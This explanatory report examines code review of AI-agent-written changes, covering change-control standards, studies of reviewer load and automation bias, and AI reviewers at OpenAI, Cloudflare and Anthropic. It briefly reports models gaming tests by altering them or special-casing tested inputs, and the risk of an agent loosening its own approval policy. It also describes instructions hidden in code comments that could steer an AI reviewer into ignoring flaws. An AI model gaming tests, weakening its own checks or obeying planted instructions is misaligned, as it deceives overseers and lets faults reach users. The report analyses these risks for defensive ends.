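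Under NIST's guidance, as given on Open Security Architecture, organisations should also let only qualified and authorised individuals access systems to initiate changes. Claude Tag's default of taking tasks from anyone in the workspace seems to conflict with this. A draft PR arguably avoids the conflict because it hasn't changed the system yet, but only if a qualified person must approve the PR before it does.

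Aviation ties its checks most directly to the harm a failure could cause. DO-178C, the standard regulators accept for airliner software, has five levels, from Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels require more verification, and more of it must be independent, meaning done by someone other than the item's developer.

The aviation standard lets a tool replace the human checker, but if nobody verifies the tool's output, the tool usually has to be qualified first, which means its user must produce evidence that it does the job reliably. That would be difficult for a language model, whose answers can vary from one run to the next. The person who instructs an agent might be able to do the independent check, depending on whether they count as a developer. That question hardly arose when the standard came out in 2011.

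### Whether more approvals prevent more failures

Many companies send important changes for review by a change advisory board, a group outside the team proposing them. NIST's guidance, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists these boards as one way to run change control, but there is little evidence that they prevent failures.

The best-known research on outside approval is in *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their main result, that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board took longer to deliver changes, released less often and were slower to restore service after a failure. Outside approval was not correlated with change failure rate. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process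 at all".

*Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, summarises a comparison of four approval policies. Teams that used peer review or had no approval process performed better, while teams that needed outside approval for every change performed worse. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. Performance in this research includes speed as well as stability, so the result for teams with no approval process doesn't show that unreviewed changes are as safe as reviewed ones.

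DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) again found problems with heavyweight approval, and DORA's guidance gives a likely reason. When approval is slow, teams release their work in larger batches, which fail more often. Members of an approval board may also not know the code well enough to understand what a change will do.

The research relies on surveys and correlations, so it can't prove that boards cause poor performance. Companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. The FCA's data gives the research some support. Boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none in 2019. The high approval rate could mean that teams prepare carefully when they expect a board review, but major changes still failed more than twice as often as others, and the FCA questioned how much assurance the boards provided. It also found that firms whose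 governance arrangements had been in place longer had fewer incidents, so its evidence doesn't favour abandoning oversight.

Having an independent reviewer is still consistent with these findings, because the approvals that did badly came from outside the team. DORA recommends peer review to satisfy separation of duties, with extra scrutiny for changes that a team flags as high-risk. An EU bank would have to check whether a teammate is independent enough, because the regulation requires separate functions, not just separate people.

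DORA warns that adding another approver after a bad outage tends to make things worse, and the cost formula helps show why. Suppose a first reviewer catches 40 percent of faults, and a second, independent reviewer catches 40 percent of the rest. For the $500,000 change, the second review is worth 0.02 × 0.60 × 0.40 × $500,000, or $2,400. If the second approver is instead a senior manager who reads only the summary and catches 2 percent of the remaining faults, that approval is worth $120, and the change may wait days for it.

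Waiting for approval also adds risk. If the team bundles ten changes into one release while it waits, and each has a 2 percent chance of a fault, the release has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one fault. When something breaks, the team has to search through ten changes, and rolling back the release also removes the changes that worked. If the shop wants a second approval for the retry, it should ask an engineer who has seen a bank's reply go missing.

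## What human reviewers check and how much they can read

A review pays for itself only if the reviewer has a fair chance of catching the fault. The 40 percent chance used in the online shop example was only an illustration. In practice, the chance depends on whether the reviewer can work out what the code should do and how much other code they have to read that week.

### Finding a fault in code that nobody on the team wrote

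Suppose an agent has written the retry code, with a tidy description and passing tests. The reviewer first has to work out what the code should do, because otherwise they can't tell whether a line is wrong. In this case, the bank must charge each purchase only once. With no human author to ask, the reviewer has to infer this from the chat thread, the older code and whatever they know about banks.

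In their theory of review from Carnegie Mellon University, Agarwal and colleagues argue that review suffers in several ways when the intent behind a change is lost. Reviewers work more slowly because they have to reconstruct the purpose before they can check the code against it. They miss more, even when they try hard, because they lack a standard to judge the code by. They also try less hard because the work is dreary. Newman, Bird and colleagues found signs of the same problem in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), for which they interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Among those who answered the question, 49 percent said that authors who couldn't explain or justify a change had become more common since AI tools arrived, and 26 percent said less common.

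Once the intent is clear, the reviewer has to model the behaviour by following the code through a particular situation. For example, the shop sends a request, the bank takes the money, the reply goes missing, and the code sends the request again. Tracing this case shows the reviewer that the second request carries a new purchase number, which they might miss if they only checked each line by itself.

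Reviewers say they rely more on their own reasoning through critical cases when an agent wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners what evidence they would accept before approving a PR. For AI-written PRs, 55.2 percent considered such reasoning sufficient, compared with 28.5 percent for human-written ones. They put less weight on test coverage.

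Reviewers have the most trouble noticing what is missing. The PR shows the lines the agent wrote but not what it left out, such as a limit on the number of attempts, or a test in which the bank takes the money but its reply is lost. The problem may also be in a part of the system that the PR doesn't touch. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an agent's change that fixed the reported problem but would almost always have broken the way people view their mail. The team noticed only after merging it.

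Reviewers usually find such gaps by asking questions, but they seem to ask fewer questions about agents' code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) sorted review conversations from 300 open-source projects by their first comment. Human reviewers were trying to understand the change in 31 percent of first comments on human-written code, compared with 17 percent on agent-written code. Reviewers may expect little from an agent's answer, or they may ask the requester somewhere researchers can't see.

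### Why tidy code with passing tests invites approval

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In older research on aviation and monitoring work, people acted on wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems the systems failed to flag. The second mistake is the greater danger in code review. A green tick from CI means that the tests passed, but a reviewer can easily take it to mean that the code is right.

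Neat code and a full description used to be reasonable clues that the author had taken care, because they required some effort. An agent produces them whether or not it has understood the problem. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security research, warns that fluent explanations and well-structured code can seem more reliable than they are. It adds that when frontier models can't pass tests honestly, they often alter the tests or write code that handles only the tested cases. A passing test result may therefore be even weaker evidence that the code works than the reviewer thinks.

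Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how often people catch faults of this kind. They had 36 people complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks, in the other two. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

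They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 percent, almost exactly the figure in the shop's illustration. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

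People who resolved a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the defect, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure makes people more careful only briefly.

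The participants had asked the agent for the code themselves, so they were closer to requesters than to independent reviewers. Most rated their Python skills as intermediate. An engineer who knows payments might do better on a single function, but would also have far more to read in a real pull request.

In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 64.9 percent said they initially had less trust in AI-written PRs. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 practitioners reviewed Python code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more detailed inspection. The researchers didn't measure how many faults participants found. Rahman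 and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to some code. An AI label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

A reviewer can therefore distrust an agent and still approve its mistakes. Suspicion doesn't help them find the mistakes, and passing tests give them a reason to stop looking. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, scepticism counteracts polish by making people read more deeply, which takes time.

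### How fast a team has to read

Suppose a team has 50 hours a week for review. The median developer in Newman and colleagues' survey reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week, so this is the combined time of about five to eight people. If they receive 100 changes a week, each 200 lines long, they have to read

100 × 200 ÷ 50 = 400 lines an hour,

with half an hour for each change. Now suppose the developers take up coding agents, the number of changes doubles, and each is half as long again. The same reviewers have to read

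200 × 300 ÷ 50 = 1,200 lines an hour,

with fifteen minutes for each change. A manager who counts PRs would see the load double, but the required reading speed has tripled. At 1,200 lines an hour, a reviewer has three seconds for each line, and those three seconds also have to cover recovering the intent, tracing the awkward cases and writing comments. To go on reading at 400 lines an hour, the team would need 150 hours of review a week, or 15 to 25 people.

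Reviewers don't need to give every line the same attention. If half of a change renames a variable in fifty files, a reviewer can safely skim that half. Agarwal and colleagues point to studies that disagree about whether agents write longer changes. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, though, 60 percent of respondents said they saw overly large changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13 percent said less often. The researchers also mention a mid-sized company where an order to double output led to a matching rise in review load.

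Fagan's inspection teams in the 1970s covered about 150 lines an hour. At that pace, a team of four would need 400 hours of meetings, or 1,600 person-hours, to inspect 60,000 lines. Those inspections found most of the known errors, but Fagan's results don't show how many more a team would miss by going faster, and they don't establish a maximum pace for modern reviewers, who have better tools. The median change at Google in the mid-2010s was 24 lines, so even the 200-line changes in the first calculation would have been large there.

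The lab study by Dissanayake and colleagues provides a newer but rough comparison. People who resolved a silent defect needed nearly eleven minutes for a task involving one function. In the second calculation, a reviewer has fifteen minutes for 300 lines.

Agarwal and colleagues try to explain what suffers when reviewers run short of time. Their theory links 26 factors, and most of the paths run through two of them: the attention a reviewer gives to a change (review depth) and the reviewer's skill. A heavier load reduces depth directly, because people skim, and indirectly, by lowering their motivation. If the team responds by spending more time on review, its members write less code, and practitioners argue that this eventually makes them worse reviewers.

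Some of these effects reinforce themselves. If a team skims the retry code, nobody learns why each purchase needs one number, and the next person to review a change to the payment service starts with less knowledge. Careful reading can also reinforce itself, because it makes reviewers better at reviewing.

The theory is still untested, but Newman and colleagues' survey supports the start of the chain. Of the respondents, 47 percent said that reviews less thorough than they wanted had become more common since AI-assisted coding, and 19 percent said less common. 56 percent agreed that review left them more mentally drained, while 24 percent disagreed. However, only 9 percent of the people invited responded, and those who felt overloaded may have been more likely to do so. AI review tools may not save reviewers time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled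 study in which the tools saved experts no time and helped them find additional minor issues but no additional serious ones.

### What public repositories record

GitHub publicly records reviews on open-source projects, so researchers can check whether people are reading agent-written code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61 percent. By their counts, a person had reviewed only about 16 percent.

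Among repositories that had both kinds of PR in the data, agent-written PRs were slightly more likely to get a review than human-written ones, so these projects don't appear to be neglecting agents' work in particular. The next table sets this comparison beside two others. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of PRs to study who merges them. Agarwal and colleagues used a different collection and followed it over time.

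| Measure | Agent-written PRs | Human-written PRs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review, same repositories | 28.9% | 34.5% | Duma and colleagues |
| At least one human reviewer, same repositories | 30.1% | 30.8% | Duma and colleagues |
| Only human reviewers, same repositories | 5.7% | 16.5% | Duma and colleagues |
| Merged by the account that submitted them (merged PRs only) | 77.5% | 57.6% | Yoshioka and colleagues |
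| Examined only by the requester or author | 40.1% | 21.5% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| No human review, mid-2025 (merged PRs only) | Over 50% | About 14% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| No human review, early 2026 (merged PRs only) | About 14% | About 14% | Agarwal and colleagues |

This table could support the claim that people review agents' work more than each other's, less, or about the same, depending largely on which PRs a researcher counts. OpenAI's Codex wrote nearly two thirds of the agent PRs in the collection that Duma and Yoshioka used, so the overall figures mostly describe how people use one product. Including abandoned PRs also changes the result, because nobody needs to review a change that its requester has dropped.

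The results depend just as much on what counts as review. Agents' PRs do well if an AI reviewer's comments count but much worse if only an independent person's judgment does, and the requester's status can reverse the comparison. Human comments also need sorting. In the repositories with both kinds of PR, 26 percent of the human comments on agent-written PRs were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues count the remaining comments, except those about automation, as human review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

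Merging is a poor substitute for any of these measures. A requester may merge a PR after a colleague has read every line. When the agent's own account submits the PR, Yoshioka and colleagues' 77.5 percent doesn't include a requester who merges it without independent review.

The fall in unreviewed changes from over half to about 14 percent is encouraging, because it suggests that projects which first merged agents' work unchecked have started to treat it like anyone else's. The findings of *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) are less encouraging. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written PRs, and covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median wait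 for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents were reliable, approved PRs to clear a growing backlog, or stopped looking closely out of habit. The researchers favour habit combined with workload, because they would expect a reviewer with well-founded trust to keep inspecting just as thoroughly. But fewer comments could also mean fewer faults, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the study didn't measure code quality. It does rule out some other explanations. The PRs didn't get smaller, and reviewers weren't becoming lenient about everything, since approval of human-written PRs in the same repositories fell over the same months.

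This trend and the one Agarwal and colleagues report could both be true, although they present theirs as the opposite. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether any person reviewed a merged change, while Yu and colleagues measured what regular reviewers did when they reviewed. A project can start requiring review of every agent's PR while each review gets lighter. The periods also barely overlap, because Yu and colleagues' data ends around July 2025, roughly when the fall in unreviewed changes begins.

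Counts of discussion are no easier to interpret. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations about agent-written code ran 11.8 percent longer than those about human-written code, but their count includes the agent's own replies, so the extra length may not reflect closer scrutiny. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to open a separate PR but couldn't, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so first. The study also covers only changes that received comments. Agarwal and colleagues, who included changes without comments, found less discussion of agents' PRs. Comments also seem to mean different things for human-written and agent-written PRs. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each extra reviewer comment was associated with slightly higher odds of merging for a human-written PR and slightly lower odds for an agent-written one.

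Lighter review would matter less if the agents' code were sound. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written PRs with the same number of human-written ones in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less so, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. This is evidence against assuming that agents' code is worse. But people in these projects mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the bug counts leave out any bugs that nobody has found yet.

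None of this transfers easily to a payment service. The repositories are public and popular, and the collection leaves out projects that ban AI-written PRs, which may include some of the most cautious. The researchers can't see company chats or how long someone spent reading before approving without comment. They also count a typo and a double charge as one change each, whereas the owner of a critical system cares mostly about the rare severe fault. In Newman and colleagues' survey, which does come from inside a company, 15 percent of respondents said that PRs they had wanted to review were merged without their review at least half the time, with no clear change since AI-assisted coding began.

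### How reviewers choose what to read

Reviewers have more changes than they can read properly, so they have started to choose which ones to spend time on. One developer, in a post quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reports how 239 practitioners in 31 countries decide which AI-written PRs deserve their time. Of the practitioners, 78 percent said the number of PRs needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

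The survey asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed CI. For all eight types of change, they were less willing when AI had written it. The biggest drop was for refactoring, which reorganises code and is meant to leave its behaviour unchanged. 52.3 percent would probably accept refactoring from a person, and 19.7 percent from an AI. This makes sense, because tests often can't confirm that behaviour is unchanged. For security-sensitive code the figures were 8.4 and 5.4 percent, so most reviewers wanted an explanation whoever had written it. Rahman and colleagues say that the gaps overstate the effect of authorship, because the AI question always came second and mentioned explanation from a human.

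Most respondents also set conditions before they start a detailed review of an AI-written PR. Two thirds want the tests to pass first, and 57 percent want a clear description of what the change is for. Only 19 percent apply the same conditions whoever wrote the code. Sixty-five percent said a vague, generic AI-written description makes them postpone or skip a review. Very large, undivided changes and missing tests for a change in behaviour were each chosen by 51 percent. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to the reviewer when the requester saves time by not explaining, checking or taking responsibility for the code.

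Respondents were describing their own habits, and the eye-tracking and lab studies give reason to doubt that reviewers are as careful as they intend to be. Some of the conditions also filter out less than others. An agent can supply passing tests and a clear description without anyone having understood the change, and the faulty retry code would have both. It is harder for an agent to meet the condition, set by 42 percent of respondents, that there be evidence a known person will maintain the code, because the reviewer can ask that person why every attempt at a purchase has to carry the same number.

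## Automated reviewers and whether they can replace human approval

Because people can't read every change properly, many companies now have an AI reviewer read each one first. An AI reviewer is a language model, usually running as an agent, that examines a pull request and reports faults. Some companies also let it block a merge, and a few products can approve a change without a person.

### How an AI reviewer works

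The first AI reviewers saw little more than the changed lines. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it the whole repository and let it run code. When checking the retry code, such a reviewer can look up how the rest of the payment service uses purchase numbers and simulate a bank that takes the money but loses the reply, although it still has to think of that test.

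Written plans also help AI reviewers find problems. In an example from Anthropic, an insurer's website gets a new panel that shows the status of a claim. The AI reviewer flags that the panel requests fresh data every time the page redraws, when an older system behind it can handle only 50 requests a second. The reviewer can account for this limit only because the team stored its plan with the code.

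*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the reviewer that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built for its own engineers. Up to seven agents read each change, each looking for one kind of problem, such as security or performance. They rank every finding as critical (it would cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it), a warning or a suggestion. A coordinating agent then merges duplicates, checks doubtful findings against the source code, drops the speculative ones and posts a single comment. Cloudflare found it especially useful to tell the agents what to ignore, because otherwise they produced a stream of theoretical warnings that developers would learn to skip.

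The number of agents depends mostly on the size of the change. A change of ten lines or fewer gets one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator, unless a file's path suggests that the file is related to security. The retry code could easily fall into this group.

Some automated reviewers also test their own findings. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Codex Security Scanned 1.2 Million Commits and Found 10,561 High-Severity Issues* (2026), OpenAI's security agent describes where a project is most exposed, ranks possible flaws by real-world impact, and then tests them in an isolated environment.

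An automated reviewer's effect on a merge depends on what it is allowed to do. If it can only comment, people decide what to do. GitHub's AI security findings work this way and don't block merges, according to GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026). Cloudflare's reviewer approves a change if it finds only suggestions or some warnings that pose no risk to the live service. It withdraws its approval if several warnings together suggest a pattern of risk, and blocks the merge if it finds anything critical. An engineer can override it by commenting "break glass", for example to release an urgent fix. Withholding approval stops a merge only if branch protection settings require the AI's approval. Otherwise a colleague's approval may be enough.

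An AI reviewer that wrongly blocks a change wastes the time of whoever overrides it, but a wrong approval can let a fault reach customers without anyone looking at the code again.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are correct, and recall is the share of the real faults that it finds. Suppose a team submits 100 changes, and 20 of them contain one fault each. A cautious reviewer comments on 10 changes and an eager one comments on 40:

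| | Cautious reviewer | Eager reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a comment | 10 | 40 |
| Real faults found | 9 | 16 |
| Precision | 90% | 40% |
| Recall | 45% | 80% |
| Faulty changes among those with no comment | 11 of 90 | 4 of 60 |

OpenAI chose precision, accepting somewhat lower recall. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy. OpenAI reports that engineers at the monitoring company Datadog ignored earlier AI review tools because the suggestions were too shallow or too noisy. If developers read only half of the eager reviewer's comments, they will learn about roughly 8 faults, fewer than the cautious reviewer's 9.

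The researchers want each comment to be worth more than the trouble it causes. They calculate its value as

chance it is correct × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment costs $25 of an engineer's time, and a false alarm wastes another $25. If each fault would cost $100, a comment from the cautious reviewer is worth $62.50 on average, and one from the eager reviewer is worth nothing. If each fault would cost $1,000, the eager reviewer's 40 comments are worth $14,400 in total, compared with $8,725 for the cautious reviewer's 10. So a more eager setting may suit a payment service better than it suits ordinary code, provided the engineers there keep reading the comments. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance through written instructions for each repository.

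Low recall is most dangerous when a team treats a clean review as approval. In the example, the cautious reviewer's silence is fairly weak evidence that a change is safe, because about 12 percent of the changes it doesn't comment on are faulty, compared with 20 percent of all changes.

Companies usually publish figures that bear on precision, which is easier to measure than the share of faults caught, because engineers can judge each comment but nobody has a list of the faults the reviewer missed. OpenAI reports that the software company Intuit confirmed and fixed 87 percent of the findings from NightFalcon, a security reviewer the two companies built together. Engineers at Anthropic marked fewer than 1 percent of its Code Review tool's findings as incorrect, according to InfoQ (2026), though some may have ignored wrong findings without marking them.

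### What companies report

In October 2025, OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and by December it was reading every pull request inside the company. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues say it prevented several critical failures, but they warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

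OpenAI has since given an AI reviewer more power. According to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026), a September summary of an article in The New Stack, every engineer's pull request now goes through an automated security review that can block the merge without human involvement. The summary doesn't include the number of merges blocked or the share blocked by mistake.

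Cloudflare reports that its system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 changes in the month to April 9, 2026, with a median time of 3 minutes 39 seconds. Engineers used the override on 288 changes, or 0.6 percent. This may mean they seldom disagree with a block, but blocks may also be rare, because Cloudflare designed the reviewer to lean towards approval.

The system also checks changes against Cloudflare's written engineering standards. Reimann reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that it has flagged close to 230,000 violations and that almost 16,000 of them, about 7 percent, led it to withhold approval. Reimann calls these 16,000 blocked merges in the introduction, but explains in the detailed account that the reviewer either withholds approval or blocks the merge, depending on severity. It does so only for mandatory rules that Cloudflare has decided to enforce,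 which gives teams time to adapt to new ones. Many violations probably aren't bugs. For instance, one rule requires engineers to document how other programs can use a service.

Anthropic's Code Review tool takes longer, averaging about 20 minutes. InfoQ reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after the company adopted the tool. It found something in 84 percent of changes with more than 1,000 lines and 31 percent of those with fewer than 50.

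On November 23, 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, which adds two agents to Code Review. PR Steward repairs failing checks and responds to review comments but can't approve or merge anything, while Claude Approvals can approve changes under a policy that the team writes and stores in the repository (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*). If the team also turns on GitHub's automatic merging, a change can be merged "without a person touching it" (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes*). A team that does this should require a person's approval for any change to the policy file, because an agent might otherwise be able to loosen its own rules.

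Anthropic's own example is a low-risk documentation fix. A customer had misunderstood some documentation, so a product manager asked Claude Tag whether a fix was under way. Claude Tag opened a correction, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed it, and it was merged that evening. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in an observe-only mode. It also warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

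Anthropic's Claude Code team merged over twice as many pull requests in September as in June, and the share it later reverted fell by more than 40 percent, according to Pogorelec. The number of reverted changes may still have grown. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40 percent, the team would have reverted 20 percent more changes. AI review was only one layer of the team's process, so the lower share can't be attributed to it alone.

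### AI reviewers in open repositories

Qodo, which sells an AI review tool, reported in 2025 that 80 percent of pull requests receive no human comments when a team turns on AI review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compares this claim with data from 3,109 pull requests from public repositories with AI-generated code. Projects merged 45.2 percent of the pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4 percent of those that only people had commented on.

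The researchers also examined 98 abandoned changes that only AI reviewers had commented on. They searched the comments for words that indicate a substantial problem, such as a crash, a security flaw or poor performance, and checked the matches by hand. For 60 percent of these changes, less than a third of the comments were about such a problem.

The lower merge rate doesn't show that the AI reviewers did a poor job. A project might abandon a change because no maintainer was interested in it, which would also explain why no person commented. Rejecting bad changes also lowers the merge rate. The researchers measured noise only in abandoned changes, so they can't tell whether merged changes had less.

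Qodo's figure doesn't show that people are unnecessary either, because someone may have carefully reviewed and approved a pull request without commenting, or nobody may have read it. How often developers act on comments is a more useful measure. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a larger analysis in which developers acted on 60 percent of human comments but only 0.9 to 19.2 percent of those from AI reviewers. OpenAI's 52.7 percent is far closer to the human figure, so the quality of AI reviewers probably varies a lot.

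### The case against mandatory human review

Monperrus argues that agents can serve all the purposes of code review. They can find defects by tracing data through the whole program, enforce style, and write explanations that spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes. They also don't get tired, and they cost less.

He then argues that requiring people to review all agent-written code is a dead end. Reviewers can't see the subtle errors in a plausible change, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. The review queue also grows as agents write more code. As AI reviewers improve, they leave fewer faults for a person to find, but the person's time costs as much as before. Monperrus concludes that an independent agent should review agents' code, with people stepping in only when that agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

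The premise that automated review costs less than human review mostly holds. Cloudflare pays an average of $1.19 per review and reviews each change an average of 2.7 times, or about $3 per change. By the earlier estimate, a human review costs $25 to $50. The saving can be smaller, since Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average price of one of its deeper reviews at $15 to $25.

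He is also right that human review doesn't scale, because people can read only a little code carefully in an hour. But he goes too far in calling the assurance from human review illusory. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved 39 percent of the defects that had passed the automatic checks. If a person catches 40 percent of whatever the cautious AI reviewer misses, the two together find 67 percent of the faults, compared with 45 percent for the AI alone. That would require the person to keep reading closely after seeing a clean AI review, which is hard.

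Monperrus claims that agents find defects as well as people do, relying partly on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair reported problems in open-source software. The best agents solve more than 80 percent of the tasks, but each task starts with a description of the problem, whereas a reviewer has to discover whether there is one. Four Signals provides newer and more direct evidence, reporting that OpenAI's review models have reached a "superhuman" level on benchmarks for both correctness and security. Monperrus may well be right about faults that a reader could find in the code itself.

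Monperrus's claim about knowledge is weaker. An agent can write an excellent explanation of the retry code, but people learn from it only if they read it, and having to approve the change gives someone a reason to read it. He accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

### When the writer and the reviewer share a blind spot

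If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may overlook the same thing both times. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and proposes using specialised security models. To reduce missed defects more generally, he also suggests requiring several independent agents, possibly based on different models, to all agree before a change goes through.

OpenAI has some evidence on how well a model reviews its own code, because its coding agent, Codex, and its reviewer use the same underlying model. The reviewer comments on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. Authors act on 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of the comments on human-written pull requests. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less computing time, its ability to find known faults fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. They still consider it similarly effective on both.

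However, their test can't detect the most worrying blind spots. It uses faults that an earlier review model found and people then confirmed, so it leaves out any fault that both missed.

Using several models as reviewers could catch more faults. If three models each find 45 percent of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they find about 83 percent (1 − 0.55³), but if they all miss the same faults, they still find only 45 percent. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, reports a case in which the models' findings were mostly different. That is encouraging if the findings were real, but lists full of false alarms would also differ.

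Attackers could also exploit a shared weakness. Monperrus warns that someone could hide instructions in a code comment to make the AI reviewer ignore a flaw, and says nobody has fully solved this problem. Cloudflare strips out tags that an author could use to disguise text as part of the reviewer's instructions, but an author could still write misleading instructions in ordinary sentences.

Adding agents doesn't guarantee more checking either, since each might leave a problem for another to catch. For the retry code, a company could guard against this by making one agent responsible for confirming that the bank charges each purchase only once, and by giving all the agents that requirement in writing.

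### Accountability and knowledge of the live system

Monperrus also considers the objection that if an AI approves a harmful change, no person has to answer for it. He replies that ethical questions belong in the requirements stage and in monitoring after release. He says design documents and dedicated reviews protect a system's architecture better than pull requests do. But a change requested through chat may have skipped the requirements and design stages, and then the approval is the only time a person considers whether the company should make the change at all.

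He would keep human approval for code where the law requires a named person to take responsibility, which covers many of the regulated systems discussed earlier. Anthropic's guidance is broader. Anthropic says separation of duties works only if a person must approve the change. It advises companies to make people the code owners of every file, cancel approvals when new code arrives, and keep the owners' login details away from agents. Claude Approvals can still work alongside these settings, but as an additional check.

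An AI reviewer may also lack information about the running system. Cloudflare says its AI reviewers can notice that a change alters how other programs must communicate with a service, but can't confirm that all those programs are ready. The reviewers also struggle with faults that depend on exact timing and with the reasons behind an old design. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) notes that some faults appear only under real traffic or when services interact. It cites a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, in which AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical faults in running systems as peer-reviewed code written by engineers. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of who wrote the code from the effect of peer review.

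A capable model's training data probably covers lost replies from a bank, since they are a common problem in payment systems. It is less likely to cover something peculiar to one company, such as the shop's bank no longer recognizing purchase numbers after a day. Switching models doesn't help if nobody has written that fact down. Monperrus accepts this in his conclusion and keeps human oversight for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen.

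Companies can supply some of the missing knowledge. NightFalcon maps how a company's services connect and checks whether its business rules hold across all of them. In OpenAI's example, one service records expense claims, another approves them and a third pays them. A user could raise a colleague's approved claim from $50 to $500, and if the edit doesn't trigger a new approval, the third service pays the higher amount. Each service may pass its own tests, and a person reviewing one of them could easily miss the flaw. Human reviewers therefore have an advantage only if they know the wider system. Once an engineer has written down the rule about purchase numbers, an AI reviewer can check it on every change, including those nobody has time to read.

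Before letting an AI reviewer approve anything, a company can run it in observe-only mode and compare the changes it would have approved with what people decided and what later went wrong. People and the AI may miss the same faults, so the company should also plant known faults in practice changes and count how many the AI finds. A clean record is still weak evidence about rare disasters. If the AI would have approved 300 changes and none caused a serious fault, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That may be acceptable for changes to button labels. Where a serious fault could cost $500,000, it would mean an average loss of up to $5,000 per change, at least a hundred times the cost of having an engineer read the change.

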